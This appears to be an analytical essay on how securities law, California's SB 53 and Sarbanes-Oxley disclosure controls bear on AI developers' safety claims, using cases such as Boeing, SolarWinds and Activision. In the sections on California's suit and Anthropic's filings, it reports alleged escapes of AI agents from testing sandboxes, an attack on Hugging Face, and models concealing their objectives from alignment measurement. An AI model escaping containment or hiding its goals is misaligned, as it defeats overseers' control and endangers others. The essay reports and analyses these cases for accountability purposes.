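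The law protects statements of opinion more than statements of fact. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. She added that a company wouldn't necessarily have to mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues. An AI developer might therefore not have to disclose a lone safety researcher's objection, though the position would be different if the whole testing team objected.

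The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a defence when private investors sue over predictions and plans, which it calls forward-looking statements. Investors can't recover if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. If the warnings were inadequate, investors must still prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The defence excludes initial public offerings and covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC. A promise about future safeguards in Anthropic's offering documents therefore falls outside the statute, while the same promise in its next annual report could qualify. OpenAI's promises don't qualify while it is private. Courts also recognise a similar defence for statements surrounded by specific warnings, which may protect these companies where the statute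 doesn't.

| Kind of safety claim | Likely defence | What would overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | It was a plan, with warnings attached | Proof that the company already knew it would not keep the promise |
| Measurement | The figure was literally accurate | Omitted runs or conditions that changed what the figure meant |
| Judgement | It was a sincere opinion | Proof of disbelief, or of an assessment much thinner than the wording implied |
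| Statement of compliance | It was too general to be false | A specific step that the company said it took and didn't |

Claims about measurements are probably the easiest to sue over. Clovis's directors kept seeing weaker figures for its cancer drug than the company published. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $142 million in cash and shares to settle with investors who had bought its stock. The SEC fined it $20 million the following year and also penalised its chief executive. The Delaware court allowed the oversight suit to proceed in 2019, two years after the investors settled. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it published a model's score on a dangerous task and left out the runs in which the model did much better, provided that investors cared about the score.

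Compliance statements are the easiest to check, but whether they are legally false depends heavily on their wording. OpenAI's remark about its Astra model, "We are applying the same principle here", is close to the language that protected Cigna. If OpenAI had said that an outside firm had approved the release, and no firm had, it could not have defended the statement as puffery.

### Boeing and SolarWinds at the SEC

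The SEC's closest precedent on product safety is its case over the Boeing 737 MAX. In November 2018, a month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a press release calling the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already found that the MCAS software posed a safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. In April 2019, after the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the certification process. By then, according to the SEC, he knew of documents that raised doubts about what Boeing had told the FAA.

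In September 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. Seven months earlier, the shareholder who objected to the Delaware settlement had failed to get even $1 million from Muilenburg. The SEC had less to prove because it alleged negligence under the Securities Act instead of deliberate fraud. A private investor suing under Rule 10b-5 couldn't have relied on negligence.

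Boeing's phrase sounds like puffery, and its lawyers would surely have said so in a contested case. The SEC treated it as misleading because of what Boeing knew about a particular defect. The SEC seems to me right about how passengers and investors would have understood the phrase, but the case settled, so no court tested that reading there.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, over a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described strong passwords and tight limits on who could reach sensitive systems. Internal messages and presentations described much weaker security. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in *SEC v. SolarWinds*, let the fraud claims over the statement proceed and wrote that the SEC had plausibly alleged "flat falsehoods" about access controls. The statement could support a fraud claim even though SolarWinds wrote it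 for customers, because investors could read it too. By the same reasoning, a safety framework or risk report on a developer's website could support a fraud claim even if the company never sent it to investors.

Engelmayer dismissed most of the rest of the case. He found the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts too general to support a fraud claim. He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity breached the legal requirement to keep adequate "internal accounting controls", because that phrase refers to financial accounting. An AI developer accused of having weak sandboxes could raise the same defense.

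The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025 and can't refile it. The SEC called the decision discretionary and said it didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of unproven allegations. The SEC's decision also shows how much this kind of enforcement depends on an agency's priorities, though investors could still bring their own suits.

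### California's ban on false safety statements

SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their published frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who made a false statement sincerely but without good reason to believe it could still put the company in breach.

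A breach of SB 53's ban on false safety claims is much easier to prove than securities fraud. The state doesn't have to prove intent, or that anyone bought a share or lost money. The ban also applies to OpenAI while it is private. But according to the penalty section as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the penalty is capped at $1 million, as for other breaches of SB 53, and only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty section also covers only large developers, so a smaller one could break the ban without facing this penalty.

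Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A finding that it had lied about catastrophic risk might matter much more than the fine, because investors could cite the finding in their own lawsuits.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to assessing each new model for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category. No tiers appeared in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

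OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project points out that this framework has no category for loss of control. Outsiders can confirm that the tiers are missing from the published documents, but not whether OpenAI assigned them privately. If it did, that would weaken the accusation that it had ignored its framework, but not the complaint that it had published too little.

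The accusation is mainly about what OpenAI failed to do, but OpenAI's reply is also a statement about compliance with the framework. The reply could be a separate violation if OpenAI had never assigned the tiers and had no reasonable basis for its confidence. OpenAI might well have a reasonable basis, such as legal advice that its older assessments satisfied the new framework.

### California's suit against OpenAI

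California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company on 16 November 2026. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers business conduct that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. Nuisance law lets the state act against a danger to the community regardless of what the company said about it.

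The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and used sandboxes secure enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. It says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped before the July attack on Hugging Face, and broke its own internal policies.

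According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure outsiders could hardly have found for themselves. If OpenAI knew about an escape before it gave an assurance, that would be strong evidence that the assurance was misleading, while an escape it discovered afterwards would show only that its safeguards had failed.

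The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, even an official with subpoena power couldn't fully check OpenAI's claims before suing. The lawsuit allows the state to seek evidence through discovery, and a judge can order OpenAI to comply.

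The state is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a misleading campaign as a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. At the maximum rate, 400 violations would reach SB 53's $1 million cap, which may help explain why the state chose the older law.

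OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General. The first point might help OpenAI argue that its conduct was reasonable by the industry's standards, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI described its own testing inaccurately. A better defence would be that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too general to deceive anyone, so the state's case may depend heavily on the exact wording of the assurances.

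Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. That suit mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, but the Florida Attorney General also alleges that the company falsely assured users the product was safe. According to PPC Land (2026), the claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Because the suit names Altman, it puts pressure on him personally, whereas SB 53's penalties fall on developers.

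### Anthropic's changing disclosure

Anthropic's share offering shows how securities law can lead a company to publish a safety claim earlier or more prominently than it otherwise might have. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that AI is greatly speeding up AI development. The company made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. On 2 November it filed an amendment adding that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

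In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Between the two filings, METR had published its own assessment of the acceleration.

Under Section 11, courts judge a registration statement as of the moment it takes effect, so Anthropic could correct the document freely until then. If the statement had taken effect with the words "may imminently meet" after the company had concluded that it had met the threshold, buyers could have argued that it presented a fact as a possibility. Facebook did this when it warned investors that someone could misuse its users' data, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2019 it paid the SEC $100 million to settle the resulting charges, and in 2023 a federal appeals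 court let investors pursue a similar claim.

This doesn't prove that fear of liability caused Anthropic's amendments, since the company's own policy or the METR assessment may have mattered as much. The disclosure also left out the internal estimates behind its conclusion, so outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in November or some months earlier. But if the statement was materially false, people who bought the shares now have a remedy they wouldn't have had over a blog post by a private company.

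### Whether liability makes companies say less

The main objection to punishing false safety claims is that companies will respond by making fewer specific claims. A developer's lawyers can see that Cigna escaped liability by being vague and that JinkoSolar got into trouble by being specific. They may advise the company to replace "an outside firm tests every sandbox" with "we take containment seriously", which outsiders cannot test.

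Candour about danger can also create legal risk. In November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's filing of 10 November, in which the company said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. The groups may struggle to show that they can sue, since private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. Even so, a cautious lawyer would notice that the complaint uses the companies' frankest statements as evidence against them.

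Studies of financial disclosure give mixed evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose more or less. Rogers and Van Buskirk's *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009) examined 827 securities class actions and found that companies gave investors less information after being sued. Skinner's *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) found that companies gave early warning of about a quarter of large negative earnings surprises, but of fewer than a tenth of other results. He attributed this partly to fear of lawsuits, because a company that announces bad news promptly is harder to accuse of hiding it. Earnings are much easier to measure than a model's dangers, so neither finding applies directly to safety claims.

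Securities law probably discourages reassurance more than it discourages warnings. When a danger materialises, a company is in a better position if it warned investors than if it told them not to worry. Anthropic's October prospectus fits this pattern. It devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and said that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned might decline as they get better at concealing their objectives. That admission is useful, but if every developer warns of every conceivable disaster, readers will find it hard to tell which warnings reflect something the company has seen.

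Losing some reassurance may be acceptable, since a false assurance about containment is worse than none. Silence about test results is the greater danger. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that silence violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A listed developer that quietly stopped publishing risk reports would therefore be fairly safe from a fraud suit, unless another law required it to publish them. SB 53 requires some publication but leaves most of the detail to the developer.

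## How Sarbanes-Oxley certification works and what it already covers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report when the company files it. A fraud suit over a safety claim, by contrast, starts after something has gone wrong, and the plaintiff has to find out what the company's leaders knew. Part of SOX already covers what a listed AI developer tells investors about safety.

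### Why Congress wanted signatures

Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it left off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, which gave it a financial incentive not to challenge Enron's accounting. In June 2002 the phone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs, largely fees for using other companies' networks, as long-term investment. This let it report profits instead of losses, because a company deducts running costs at once but spreads the cost of an investment over many years.

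The former chief executives of Enron and WorldCom both said they hadn't understood their companies' accounts. Jeffrey Skilling, who ran Enron until a few months before it collapsed, told Congress that he wasn't an accountant, and WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers later told a jury much the same. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) on 30 July 2002, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy.

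The SEC's 2002 rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, put Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley into effect. It requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer each to certify the "financial and other information" in every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's disclosure controls, which are the procedures that bring them the information its filings must contain, and state whether those controls work. If they know of serious weaknesses in the financial controls, or of any fraud by staff with an important role in those controls, they must tell the auditor and the board's audit committee.

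The words "based on my knowledge" protect an officer whose subordinates have deceived him. But an officer who claims that nobody told him has also certified that he set up a system to keep him informed. Allen's *Caremark* opinion gave directors a similar responsibility six years earlier, though they don't have to certify each quarter that they have met it.

Shareholders can't sue under Section 302 itself. They can cite a false certification in a fraud suit, but they still have to prove the officer's state of mind. The SEC can penalise the officer directly.

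Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate, in which the officers state that the report fully complies with the federal reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. The statute doesn't explain how certifying "willfully" differs from certifying knowingly. Both tiers require knowledge, so neither applies to an officer who was merely careless.

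Convictions can be hard to get even with strong evidence. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

A prosecutor might try to use Section 906 against an officer who certified an annual report containing a false safety claim, since the reporting requirements forbid companies to omit material facts if the omission makes the rest of the report misleading. The prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew the claim was misleading when signing.

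### Testing the financial controls

Section 404 of SOX adds a yearly examination of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that make a company's financial statements reliable, so that investors don't have to rely only on the honesty of the people who sign the certifications. Section 404(a) requires management to assess these controls as of the last day of the financial year and publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give its own opinion on the controls, called an attestation.

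The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) sets out who needs an attestation under the current rules. The largest companies, called large accelerated filers, need one. They have at least $700 million of stock held by outside investors, have been filing reports for a year and have filed at least one annual report. Most companies with between $75 million and $700 million of such stock also need an attestation, unless their annual revenue is below $100 million. Congress exempted smaller companies. It also exempted "emerging growth companies", which are recently listed and have revenue below $1.235 billion, for up to five years.

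Management and the auditor both need a framework to judge the controls against. A company may choose which one to use, but according to FindLaw's summary, the SEC requires it to be unbiased, permit consistent measurement, include every relevant factor and suit the purpose. The vast majority of American companies use the framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. The SEC endorsed this framework by name.

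COSO's framework has five components. Assessors look at whether leaders take controls seriously, how the company identifies its risks, what checks it has put in place, whether information reaches the people who need it, and whether anyone monitors the checks. COSO designed the framework for operations and legal compliance as well as financial reporting, but Section 404 only requires companies to apply it to financial reporting.

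Under a standard called AS 2201, auditors start from the financial statements, pick out the figures that could be seriously wrong, consider how an error might arise, and test the controls that ought to catch it. They have to establish that a control is well designed and that staff carry it out, and asking the staff is not enough evidence on its own.

### An accounting example

A hypothetical company, tempted as WorldCom was to record expenses as assets, lists $2 billion of new data-centre equipment as an asset in its accounts. By doing so, it makes what auditors call an assertion, here that the money bought equipment that will last for years and did not go to running costs such as electricity. To support the assertion, the company has a control under which staff need an invoice and the approval of an accountant in another department to move more than $1 million from an expense account to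 an asset account. Staff made 310 of these transfers during the year, worth $600 million in total.

The auditor first determines that the rule would catch a bad transfer if everyone followed it. To test whether people do follow it, the auditor picks 40 transfers and asks to see the invoice and the approval for each. The paperwork is in order for 34 of them, but the accountant approved the other six without seeing an invoice. This is a control deficiency even if all six payments were for equipment, because the check didn't work as the company intended.

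The deficiency's severity depends on how likely an error is to get through and how big it could be. The company made a pre-tax profit of $500 million, and the auditor treats an error of $25 million as material (5% of profit is a common rule of thumb). The control failed in 15% of the sample. If the sample is typical, staff moved about $90 million without proper support, so a material error is a reasonable possibility.

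The company could still avoid the most serious finding, a material weakness, if another control would catch the error. It points out that the finance chief compares equipment spending with the budget every quarter. But she only asks about differences above $60 million, so she would miss a $25 million error. The auditor therefore concludes that the company has a material weakness.

A company with even one material weakness can't describe its financial controls as effective, and the auditor has to give an adverse opinion on them. The accounts may still be accurate. The auditor can test more transactions and, if they were recorded correctly, approve the accounts despite the adverse opinion on the controls. Investors therefore learn about a faulty control even if it hasn't yet produced a false figure.

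### Who inspects the auditors

Companies pay the firms that audit them, and Enron had shown that this could compromise an audit. SOX created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards, including AS 2201, and to inspect audit firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Its staff review selected audits and consider whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinions.

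The board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it in 2025, but it now has less money and mostly new leaders. The SEC appoints its five members and must approve its budget and standards. In January 2026 the SEC named four new members, including chairman Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026). The 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and it cuts the chairman's pay by 52%, to about $323,000 (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026)).

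One board member wanted deeper cuts. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, the member noted that preliminary results showed audit deficiencies falling in both 2024 and 2025, and argued that this should justify a smaller budget if rising deficiencies had justified a bigger one. That doesn't quite follow, since audits may have improved because the firms expected to be inspected.

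In April, Logothetis said that the board's inspectors should start using audit firms' internal assessments to find the riskiest clients and accounts, which could let the board inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). But if a firm has underestimated a client's risk, inspectors who rely on its assessment could overlook that client too.

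### Where safety claims fall

Nothing in the Sarbanes-Oxley process tests a claim that a model is safe, because ICFR covers only financial statements. Safety problems affect the accounts when they have financial consequences. If a developer's agents broke into another company's systems and the developer expected to pay compensation, its accounts might have to include the liability. The auditor could then test the controls over that estimate, but would have no reason to test the sandbox meant to contain the agents. The SolarWinds judge similarly refused to treat cybersecurity as an accounting control.

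Disclosure controls are broader. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023) quotes the SEC's definition, Rule 13a-15(e), which covers procedures for giving management, in time for a decision, the "information required to be disclosed" in the company's filings. The information can be non-financial, as Ropes & Gray's *SEC Issues Final Rules Certification and Disclosure Controls and Procedures* (2002) explained, and the controls also cover the "current reports" that announce major events between regular reports. The SEC recommended that companies set up a committee to decide what is important enough to disclose.

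| | ICFR | Disclosure controls |
|---|---|---|
| What they support | The financial statements | Everything the company's SEC reports must contain |
| Who evaluates them | Management, once a year | The chief executive and finance chief, every quarter |
| Does an auditor attest to them? | Yes, at larger companies | No |
| What the public sees | Management's report, any material weakness and the auditor's opinion | A brief conclusion about whether they are effective |
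| After an AI accident | Do they produce a sound estimate of the cost? | Does news of the accident reach the people who write the filings? |

A listed company's annual report normally has to describe the main risks of investing in it. Anthropic's prospectus, as Nolan reported, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Section 302 applies only to quarterly and annual reports, so nobody had to certify the prospectus under it, although Section 11 does cover the prospectus. Once Anthropic makes such a statement in an annual report, Dario Amodei and the chief financial officer will have to certify that, as far as they know, it isn't misleading. They will also have to certify the process meant to bring them the facts.

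Executives don't have to certify blog posts or risk reports, because no SEC rule requires a company to file them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report's most serious disclosure was that these filters had been off for eleven months. Anthropic was still private then, but a listed company could have published the same report without anyone certifying it.

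If a listed developer described its bioweapon filters in an annual report, however, its disclosure controls ought to ensure that whoever drafted the passage knew about a gap like that one. This is useful but quite limited, because the officers certify that bad news would reach them, not that anybody has run the right tests. If a company never looks for a dangerous capability, its officers may not learn of it even if the disclosure controls work perfectly.

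### First American and Activision Blizzard

The SEC can bring a case over disclosure controls without showing that the company misled anyone. In 2021 it fined First American Financial, a real-estate title insurer, about $488,000. After a journalist told the company that its website was exposing customers' documents, executives issued a statement and a filing without knowing that security staff had found the flaw months earlier and failed to fix it.

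OpenAI's July incident was similar in some ways, since one of its teams had seen warning signs long before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is private, but the SEC could reasonably ask a listed developer why such warnings had not gone beyond the team.

The SEC went much further in February 2023 against Activision Blizzard, a video game company. According to *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (SEC, 2023), the company couldn't properly assess whether its disclosures about its workforce were adequate. Activision had told investors that it might struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. The SEC reasoned that complaints of workplace misconduct were "relevant" to that risk, so the company should have had a system for collecting and assessing them. Activision agreed to pay $35 million without admitting or denying the findings.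 The payment also settled a separate charge that it had broken a rule protecting whistleblowers.

By the same reasoning, an AI developer that warns investors its models might evade human control would need to collect reports of escapes from every research team, along with staff complaints about them, and get them to the people who write its filings. These disclosure controls should produce a count of escapes like the one in California's complaint against OpenAI without a subpoena, though management would still decide whether to publish it.

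Hester Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, opposed the Activision order. She called the reported harassment deeply concerning but wrote that "it is not our concern", and accused her colleagues of contorting the securities laws to find a connection. She argued that the SEC had turned a common warning to investors about recruitment into a duty to gather and analyse employees' complaints.

The wording of the rule supports Peirce. It covers information that a company is *required* to disclose, but the SEC had described the complaints only as relevant to something the company disclosed. Pay and commuting times are also relevant to keeping staff, so a relevance test would cover far more than the rule's wording does. If each warning obliges a company to build another reporting system, its lawyers may also advise it to give fewer warnings.

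Her objection has less force for a developer that warns about loss of control, because an escaped model is an example of that danger, whereas misconduct complaints are only one of many things that might make it harder for a company to recruit. Even so, I don't expect developers' lawyers to worry much about Activision at the moment. The case settled, so no court tested the SEC's theory. In the SolarWinds case, Engelmayer dismissed a disclosure-controls claim because the company had a system for reporting security incidents to senior staff, and misjudging a couple of them didn't make the system inadequate. The SEC later dropped that case, which suggests it has little interest in bringing another like Activision.

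### Anthropic's timetable

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Its first regular report should be the annual report for 2026. SEC rules would not have let the registration take effect in mid-November with accounts that ended in June, so the prospectus had to include third-quarter results, and Anthropic doesn't need to report them separately. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) predicted in October that a later amendment would add those figures.

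The dates below assume that Anthropic's financial year ends in December and that the current rules stay in place.

| Report | Due | What it must include |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report for 2026 | 31 March 2027 | Section 302 and 906 certifications, and a conclusion about disclosure controls; no Section 404 reports |
| Report for the first quarter of 2027 | 17 May 2027 | The same certifications and a new conclusion about disclosure controls |
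| Annual report for 2027 | 29 February 2028 | The certifications, plus management's first report on ICFR and the auditor's attestation |

The Section 404 reports come later because the SEC gives newly listed companies a transition period. A company doesn't have to provide either report until it has filed, or was required to file, an annual report for the previous year. Its first annual report includes a standard sentence saying that the Section 404 reports are missing. Until those reports are required, the officers can also omit the part about their responsibility for ICFR from their Section 302 certificates. The SEC introduced this relief in 2006, reasoning that companies already have a lot to do when they list.

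Anthropic ticked the box for a "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its registration statement. That category normally contains the smallest companies, but Anthropic can use it even after a record share sale because size doesn't count until a company has been filing reports for a year and has filed an annual report. Anthropic should meet both conditions by the end of 2027. It didn't tick the box for an emerging growth company, and its revenue is far too high for that exemption. Under current rules, its auditor will therefore have to attest to its controls the first time management assesses them.

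Investors will have owned the shares for about 15 months by then. The wait matters very little for safety claims because neither Section 404 report covers them. The certification of disclosure controls, which does bear on those claims, is due in March 2027.

### The SEC's plan to relax the rules

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a change that would delay Anthropic's first attestation by four more years, to its annual report for 2031, filed in early 2032. Section 404(b) would apply only to large accelerated filers, and a company would become one only after filing reports for 60 months and having at least $2 billion of stock held by outside investors for two consecutive years. Management would still have to publish its own assessment of the controls starting in 2028.

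Some companies that have already listed would benefit too. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), if the rules take effect in 2027, a company would reassess its status as of 31 December 2026. SpaceX would get much the same delay as Anthropic. Nothing would change for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which have been public for far longer than five years.

A part of the proposal that matters more for safety claims would let newly listed companies of any size leave risk factors out of their quarterly and annual reports. If Anthropic did so, a large part of what it tells investors about catastrophic risk could disappear from the documents its officers certify. It would have a good reason to keep the warnings, because they help protect its predictions from fraud suits. But it could decide how much to include, as long as what remained wasn't misleading.

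The SEC says the costs of being public discourage companies from listing. The number of companies filing the standard domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and the SEC cites evidence that Section 404 burdens smaller firms more. It also notes that companies could voluntarily pay for an attestation if investors wanted one. This argument for excusing companies from attestation is sensible for a small manufacturer but weak for Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's account had $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public. The SEC seems aware of this problem, since it asked whether the largest newly public companies should face attestation sooner.

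George Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the plan as drafted. He argues that Congress meant the lighter rules for emerging growth companies to be temporary, and that the SEC's plan would make them the norm for about 81% of the companies the agency analysed. He also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt so many companies.

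The SEC has separately proposed half-yearly reports on a new Form 10-S, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Significant Amendments to Filer Status and Disclosure Requirements*. At a company that reported this way, the chief executive and finance chief would certify two reports a year instead of four, so up to six months could pass before they had to certify a report covering anything the company had learned about its models.

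The SEC was still considering the filer changes at the end of October. They could affect OpenAI most, since it hasn't listed yet. If it went public in 2027, its first attestation would probably be due in early 2029 under the current rules and in early 2033 under the proposed ones.

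## Whether Section 404 made company disclosures more reliable

The SEC's plan would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need an auditor's attestation. How much investors would lose depends on what Section 404 has achieved since larger listed companies began complying with it in late 2004. Accounting researchers have two decades of data on this, while no comparable data exist on AI developers' safety claims. The accounting research is therefore the best available guide to whether companies publish more reliable statements when they have to examine their own controls and let an auditor check them.

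### How researchers measure reliability

Researchers can't directly observe how truthful a company's accounts are, so they use indirect measures. The simplest is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement is good evidence that the original accounts were wrong, but a company that has never restated may just have avoided detection.

The number of restatements also rises when people look harder for errors. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, cites data showing that restatements peaked in 2006, soon after larger companies began complying with Section 404. They peaked again in 2021, when shell companies known as SPACs had to correct a technical accounting error. Restatements fell by almost a fifth in 2025, as Hood (2026) reported in *Financial restatements drop 18%*, continuing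 a long decline. The decline could mean companies make fewer mistakes, or that they and their auditors find fewer.

The other common measure uses accruals, which are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. A company that ships goods in December and gets paid in March counts the sale as December revenue, so its profit runs ahead of its cash. Accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will pay, and managers who want a higher profit can bend those estimates. Researchers therefore work out what accruals a company of its kind would normally have. A typical version of the model is:

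expected accruals = a + b × (growth in revenue, minus growth in unpaid customer bills) + c × (property and equipment)

Researchers divide every term by the company's total assets and estimate a, b and c from other companies in the same industry and year. Abnormal accruals are the part the model doesn't predict. Suppose a company reports a profit of $30 million on $18 million of operating cash, so its accruals are $12 million. If the model predicts $8 million, the remaining $4 million is abnormal. Managers may have inflated the profit by that amount, or the company may have had a genuine rush of orders on credit. Researchers can learn very little about any one company from this measure, but they can use it to find patterns across thousands.

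A comparison of companies that need an attestation with those that don't seems at first to favour the law. The rates below come from the SEC's 2026 proposal.

| Type of company | Must an auditor attest? | Management reported ineffective controls, 2021–2024 | Company later corrected a material error, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | Yes | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Accelerated filers | Yes, with some exceptions | 15.7% | 4.8% |
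| Non-accelerated filers | No | 41.8% | 5.4% |

But the exempt companies are smaller, and often younger and losing money, so they would probably have more trouble with their controls under any rules. The gap in restatements between the last two rows is also surprisingly small, although the SEC notes that many exempt companies have little or no revenue and therefore less to misstate.

The same problem affects any comparison between companies that report weaknesses and companies that don't. Those that report them tend to be more complicated or in worse financial shape, and either trait makes accounts less reliable on its own. Reporting a weakness also requires someone to have looked for it and admitted finding it.

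Comparing the years before and after 2002 doesn't separate the law's effect from the effects of other events around the same time. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018) describes isolating the law's effect as an important challenge for the whole field. Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, the stock market had fallen sharply, and finance chiefs had seen executives from Enron and WorldCom arrested.

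### Whether the accounts improved

One way around the problem is to follow the same companies over time. In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation*, Ashbaugh Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2006) first showed that companies reporting control problems had larger abnormal accruals, and accruals that matched their cash flows less closely. Since that alone proves little, they then looked at companies that had reported a problem and later fixed it. Where an auditor confirmed the fix, accrual quality rose compared with companies that had not fixed their problems. When an auditor's opinion on the controls changed from one year to the next, accrual quality tended to change in the same direction.

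This is fairly persuasive evidence that controls affect the accounts, because a company's size and industry hardly change in a year. But a new finance chief might have repaired the controls and cleaned up the accounts at the same time, without one causing the other. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues tested whether good controls help, not whether the law produced them.

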